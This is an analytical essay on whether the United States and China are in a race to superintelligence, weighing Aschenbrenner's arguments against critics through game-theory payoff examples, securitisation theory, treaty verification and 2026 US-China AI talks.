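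Chinese companies make good models. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek and Zhipu released strong models soon afterwards, and all three companies let users download the trained models. American labs have since released newer models, but Zhou judges that the gap between the best American and Chinese models is still narrowing.

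Catching up in AI does not require racing to superintelligence. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, argues that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption and integration with the physical world.

Chinese state media have also described AI as a race. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1 model. Xinhua celebrated R1 as an arrival out of nowhere that had put China in the lead, and later said the model had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold the country back. But Xinhua's story was about national pride and escape from a blockade, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim concerns a narrower story in which China seeks permanent dominance through superintelligence.

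The historian Niall Ferguson, who has long described relations between the United States and China as a second cold war, says the two countries are in a race. He is right if they are racing for economic and military advantage from AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that they compete for this. The disagreement is over whether the Chinese state is also racing for a decisive lead, and the public evidence favours Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that it is.

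### How Aschenbrenner's predictions have fared

Aschenbrenner expected American labs to stay well ahead in algorithms unless China stole their methods. But DeepSeek trained R1 with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals needed. It used H800s, chips that Nvidia had made less powerful so it could sell them in China under the export controls. Theft or imitation may have played a part in China's progress, but Aschenbrenner still underrated what Chinese engineers could do with limited resources.

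So far, China has been less able to outbuild the United States than Aschenbrenner feared. He was right that electricity would become a tight limit, and Zhou reports that people in the industry widely believe power has replaced chips as the main constraint on AI's growth worldwide. China has the power but still lacks the chips. Aschenbrenner left open how many chips China could make, and this turned out to matter more than he suggested.

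Aschenbrenner's central prediction was that Beijing would "wake up" to AGI and make an all-out effort to build it. Chinese companies have woken up, and the government has begun to discuss the subject. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence". No all-out effort has appeared, but his timetable runs to the end of the decade, so the prediction could still come true.

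Aschenbrenner's best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a state that is not racing today can start late. China already has labs close to the frontier, plenty of electricity and a government for which AI is, in Sheehan's words to Thompson, "far and away the technology they care the most about". The government could quickly decide to pool the country's chips, and the AI+ Initiative would give no advance sign of it.

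The weak point of this reply is timing. If a lead of months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner thought it might be, a government that waits for proof of AGI before committing has probably waited too long, unless it can steal the finished model. If it could catch up without stealing, a short lead would matter less than he claimed, and the United States would have less reason to race for one. His argument therefore depends heavily on theft, and his advice to secure the labs makes sense even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about what the Chinese government wants.

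## Can talk of a race cause one, and could the two states agree on limits?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of a race could cause one rests on the security dilemma, a concept from international relations. One state takes steps to protect itself. A rival cannot tell whether those steps are defensive, so it feels threatened and responds in kind, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a contest. Chinese officials could see a closely guarded American superintelligence project as a bid for domination, even if Washington considered it prudent, because they can read Aschenbrenner's account of how a lead might defeat a nuclear deterrent.

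States can also race against rivals that are not racing. In the late 1950s many American officials believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but the United States was ahead. The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German bomb and continued after the German effort had failed.

### How a belief can start a race

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. The table shows what one state gets in each case, and the same payoffs apply to the other.

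| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be one state's estimate of the chance that its rival will race. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, while racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Holding back is better when p is below one third. A state that puts p at 0.2 expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. If its estimate rises to 0.4, the figures become 2.4 and 2.6, so it races.

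Suppose both states start at 0.2, and an influential essay persuades one that the right figure is 0.4. That state starts building. Its rival sees the construction, concludes that a race has begun, and builds too. Each now gets 2 instead of 4, and readers can point to the rival's data centres as proof that the essay was right.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better by 1 + p, whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. Opinions about the rival's intentions no longer affect the choice, so talk can't start a race by changing them. An essay could still matter by alerting a government that had not noticed what was at stake, which is roughly how Aschenbrenner described China in 2024.

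Aschenbrenner and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree partly about which of these games the two countries are in. Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout from a treaty fits the version in which racing alone pays 5, while the charge of self-fulfilling prophecy fits the version in which it pays 3. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a decisive lead plausible, so the lower payoff has to come from racing alone being dangerous for the racer as well, through war or through losing control of what it builds. Mowshowitz's greater pessimism about control may explain why he was more open than Aschenbrenner to an agreement, since winning the race is less tempting if the winner may lose control of what it builds.

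How bad it is to be left behind also matters. If the state that holds back alone gets −10 instead of 0, holding back makes sense only while p is below one in thirteen (about 8 percent). So a belief in decisive strategic advantage makes restraint fragile even where both sides would prefer it. This supports Aschenbrenner's case that a treaty would be unstable, but it also means that a little alarm could start a race.

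### Securitisation and Futerman's essay

Race talk can change more than beliefs about a rival. In a 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the existence of something people value, usually the state, and the declaration succeeds only if the audience accepts it. The size of the danger does not determine whether this happens.

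Gideon Futerman applied the theory to Aschenbrenner in a July 2024 forum essay, *Against Aschenbrenner*. The essay is separate from Ó hÉigeartaigh's response, though their objections overlap. In Futerman's example, pollution from a coal plant near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if a missile from the plant's country killed five people, the neighbour would seriously consider bombing the launch site.

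Futerman took his main evidence from Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto examined ten attempts to get governments to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity. They included the international control of atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that such attempts fail when the great powers do not agree that the common danger takes priority, and that the language of national survival usually prevails. The record also includes at least partial successes, including the ozone hole, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons.

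Futerman then placed "Situational Awareness" on the national side of this divide. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three described a race with China. He concluded that Aschenbrenner was using the kind of framing that had been associated with failure in Sears's cases. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, he doubted that Washington would use a lead to be cautious, because a government would have to treat AI as a matter of national survival to build the lead, then stop doing so to slow down.

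The word counts are weak evidence, since Aschenbrenner wrote at length about controlling superintelligence without needing the word "humanity". Sears's cases are better evidence, but they don't show what caused what. The United States and the Soviet Union were already rivals when they failed to agree on controlling atomic energy in 1946, and that rivalry could explain both the language of national survival and the failure. The doubt about whether a country with a lead would use it to slow down is harder to answer. The Manhattan Project's managers did not slow down when they learned that the project had outlasted its rival.

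Futerman also argued that if AGI required the enormous sums Aschenbrenner expected, it would come much later without a national emergency to justify the spending, so little would be lost by pausing. This argument has held up less well, because private companies have since found hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres without any government project.

A reader of the essay objected that Futerman had treated the matter as a choice between narratives and ignored incentives. The reader quoted a passage in which Aschenbrenner explains why he thinks a treaty would not hold. Futerman conceded that he had missed it and that Aschenbrenner had given the alternative slightly more thought than he had allowed. The reader, who also found Aschenbrenner too dismissive of cooperation, replied that Futerman still had to show that securitisation was more dangerous on balance than attempting cooperation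 that might prove unstable. Futerman answered that Sears's cases already provided some evidence for this. He accepted that the instability of agreements was the strongest argument against his own hopes for a regime to stop AGI, but he denied that Aschenbrenner's conclusion followed. He argued that even if no treaty were possible, governments could handle AI through ordinary politics, with technical standards and safety tests.

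### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, five months after "Situational Awareness" appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted that officials would soon ask for such a program. The recommendation is a test of how much essays like his influence events.

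The timing and the shared analogy suggest some influence, as does the judgement in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream. But none of this shows that the commissioners got the idea from him. Altman had told intelligence officials about a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017, so the comparison had been circulating in Washington for years. Nor was Aschenbrenner the only person making the case in 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists him alongside Altman, who published an article in the Washington Post that July, and Amodei, who called in October for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. The Commission also exists to advise Congress on the security side of relations with China, so it already had reason to worry about Chinese technology.

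Later events are a better guide to how race talk affects policy. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the case for a race to superintelligence had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. Most of Washington still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require racing to superintelligence. The Trump administration then adopted the language of a race in its AI Action Plan, but used it mainly to justify lighter regulation and faster building by private companies, whereas the Commission's programme would have put government money behind a single goal.

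The Commission's recommendation is evidence only about the American half of a self-fulfilling prophecy and leaves open how Beijing would respond. The idea reached an official body quickly, but the policies that followed left much of it out, and its vocabulary spread much further than the plan did. Chinese officials hear that vocabulary, so the effect is real, but it is smaller than the one Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

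### Whether racing defeats itself

Aschenbrenner rejected an early treaty because either side could break out of it and win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Futerman and Corin Katzke used his own assumptions to argue that a race would be extremely dangerous for the state that started it. They granted that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

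The critique's most original argument is about war. A nuclear power that sees its rival approaching a decisive advantage has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. China might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but construction on that scale is hard to conceal. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but the race would then have to be too close to leave the safety margin Aschenbrenner wanted. Preventing China from stealing the work would protect the American lead but make an attack more tempting.

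Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. They argued that the danger is greatest in the world Aschenbrenner described. Only very rapid progress would give one state a decisive lead, they reasoned, and rapid progress leaves the least time to develop methods of control. They also feared, as Rendall and colleagues do, that winning the race could end democracy in the winning country.

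They concluded from these dangers that the two states face a trust dilemma, the game in the example above, in which a state does worse by racing alone than it would if both held back. In their version, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way with the row player first, gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but their text requires the reverse.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

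That comfortable threshold comes from the payoffs they chose. Falling behind is only slightly worse than racing, because they treat a race as nearly a disaster already. A government confident that it could control superintelligence and deter an attack would put the value of racing alone far above 2, perhaps above 10, and would face a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how much depends on such judgements. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If Washington regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, it will build. If it put the chance of China building superintelligence at 5 percent instead, it would hold back.

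The paper shows that Aschenbrenner's breakout argument depends on both a decisive advantage and governments believing that the winner would survive its victory, though it does not refute the argument. Aschenbrenner himself called the intelligence explosion extremely dangerous, so it is odd that he gave this danger so little weight in judging whether two frightened governments might agree to stop.

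### Checking that a rival keeps its word

An agreement would need some way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections tend to reveal either too little to reassure the other side or so much that they expose military secrets. Inspection is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the wider economy does not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because no economy would depend on a system that did not exist yet. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could also help.

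Limits would be hard to verify because commercial labs already train their most capable models in huge data centres built for ordinary business. Satellite images can reveal the buildings but not whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to automate AI research. A treaty that let both states keep these data centres would leave each with much of what it needed for a breakout. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. DeepSeek's progress with limited chips is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. A ban on new giant clusters would be easier to check than a ban on a particular use of existing ones, but it would achieve less the longer construction goes on.

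### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks have moved faster than readers of either side of the 2024 argument might have expected. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In terms of the worked example, such insight could lower or raise each side's estimate of the probability that the other is racing.

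The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited the White House later that month. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report incidents. The next day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another round due in November.

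Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on Bessent's speech, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to this reasoning, which Trump gave while he was setting up the talks.

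Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work. The pledge would also be very hard to verify, since an outsider cannot see whether an officer has weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

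These agreements show that two governments can compete over AI and still discuss its risks, so the race narrative has not stopped all cooperation. But they do not test Aschenbrenner's argument about treaties, because neither government has announced any limit on how capable its models may become.

Washington meanwhile continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's view that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
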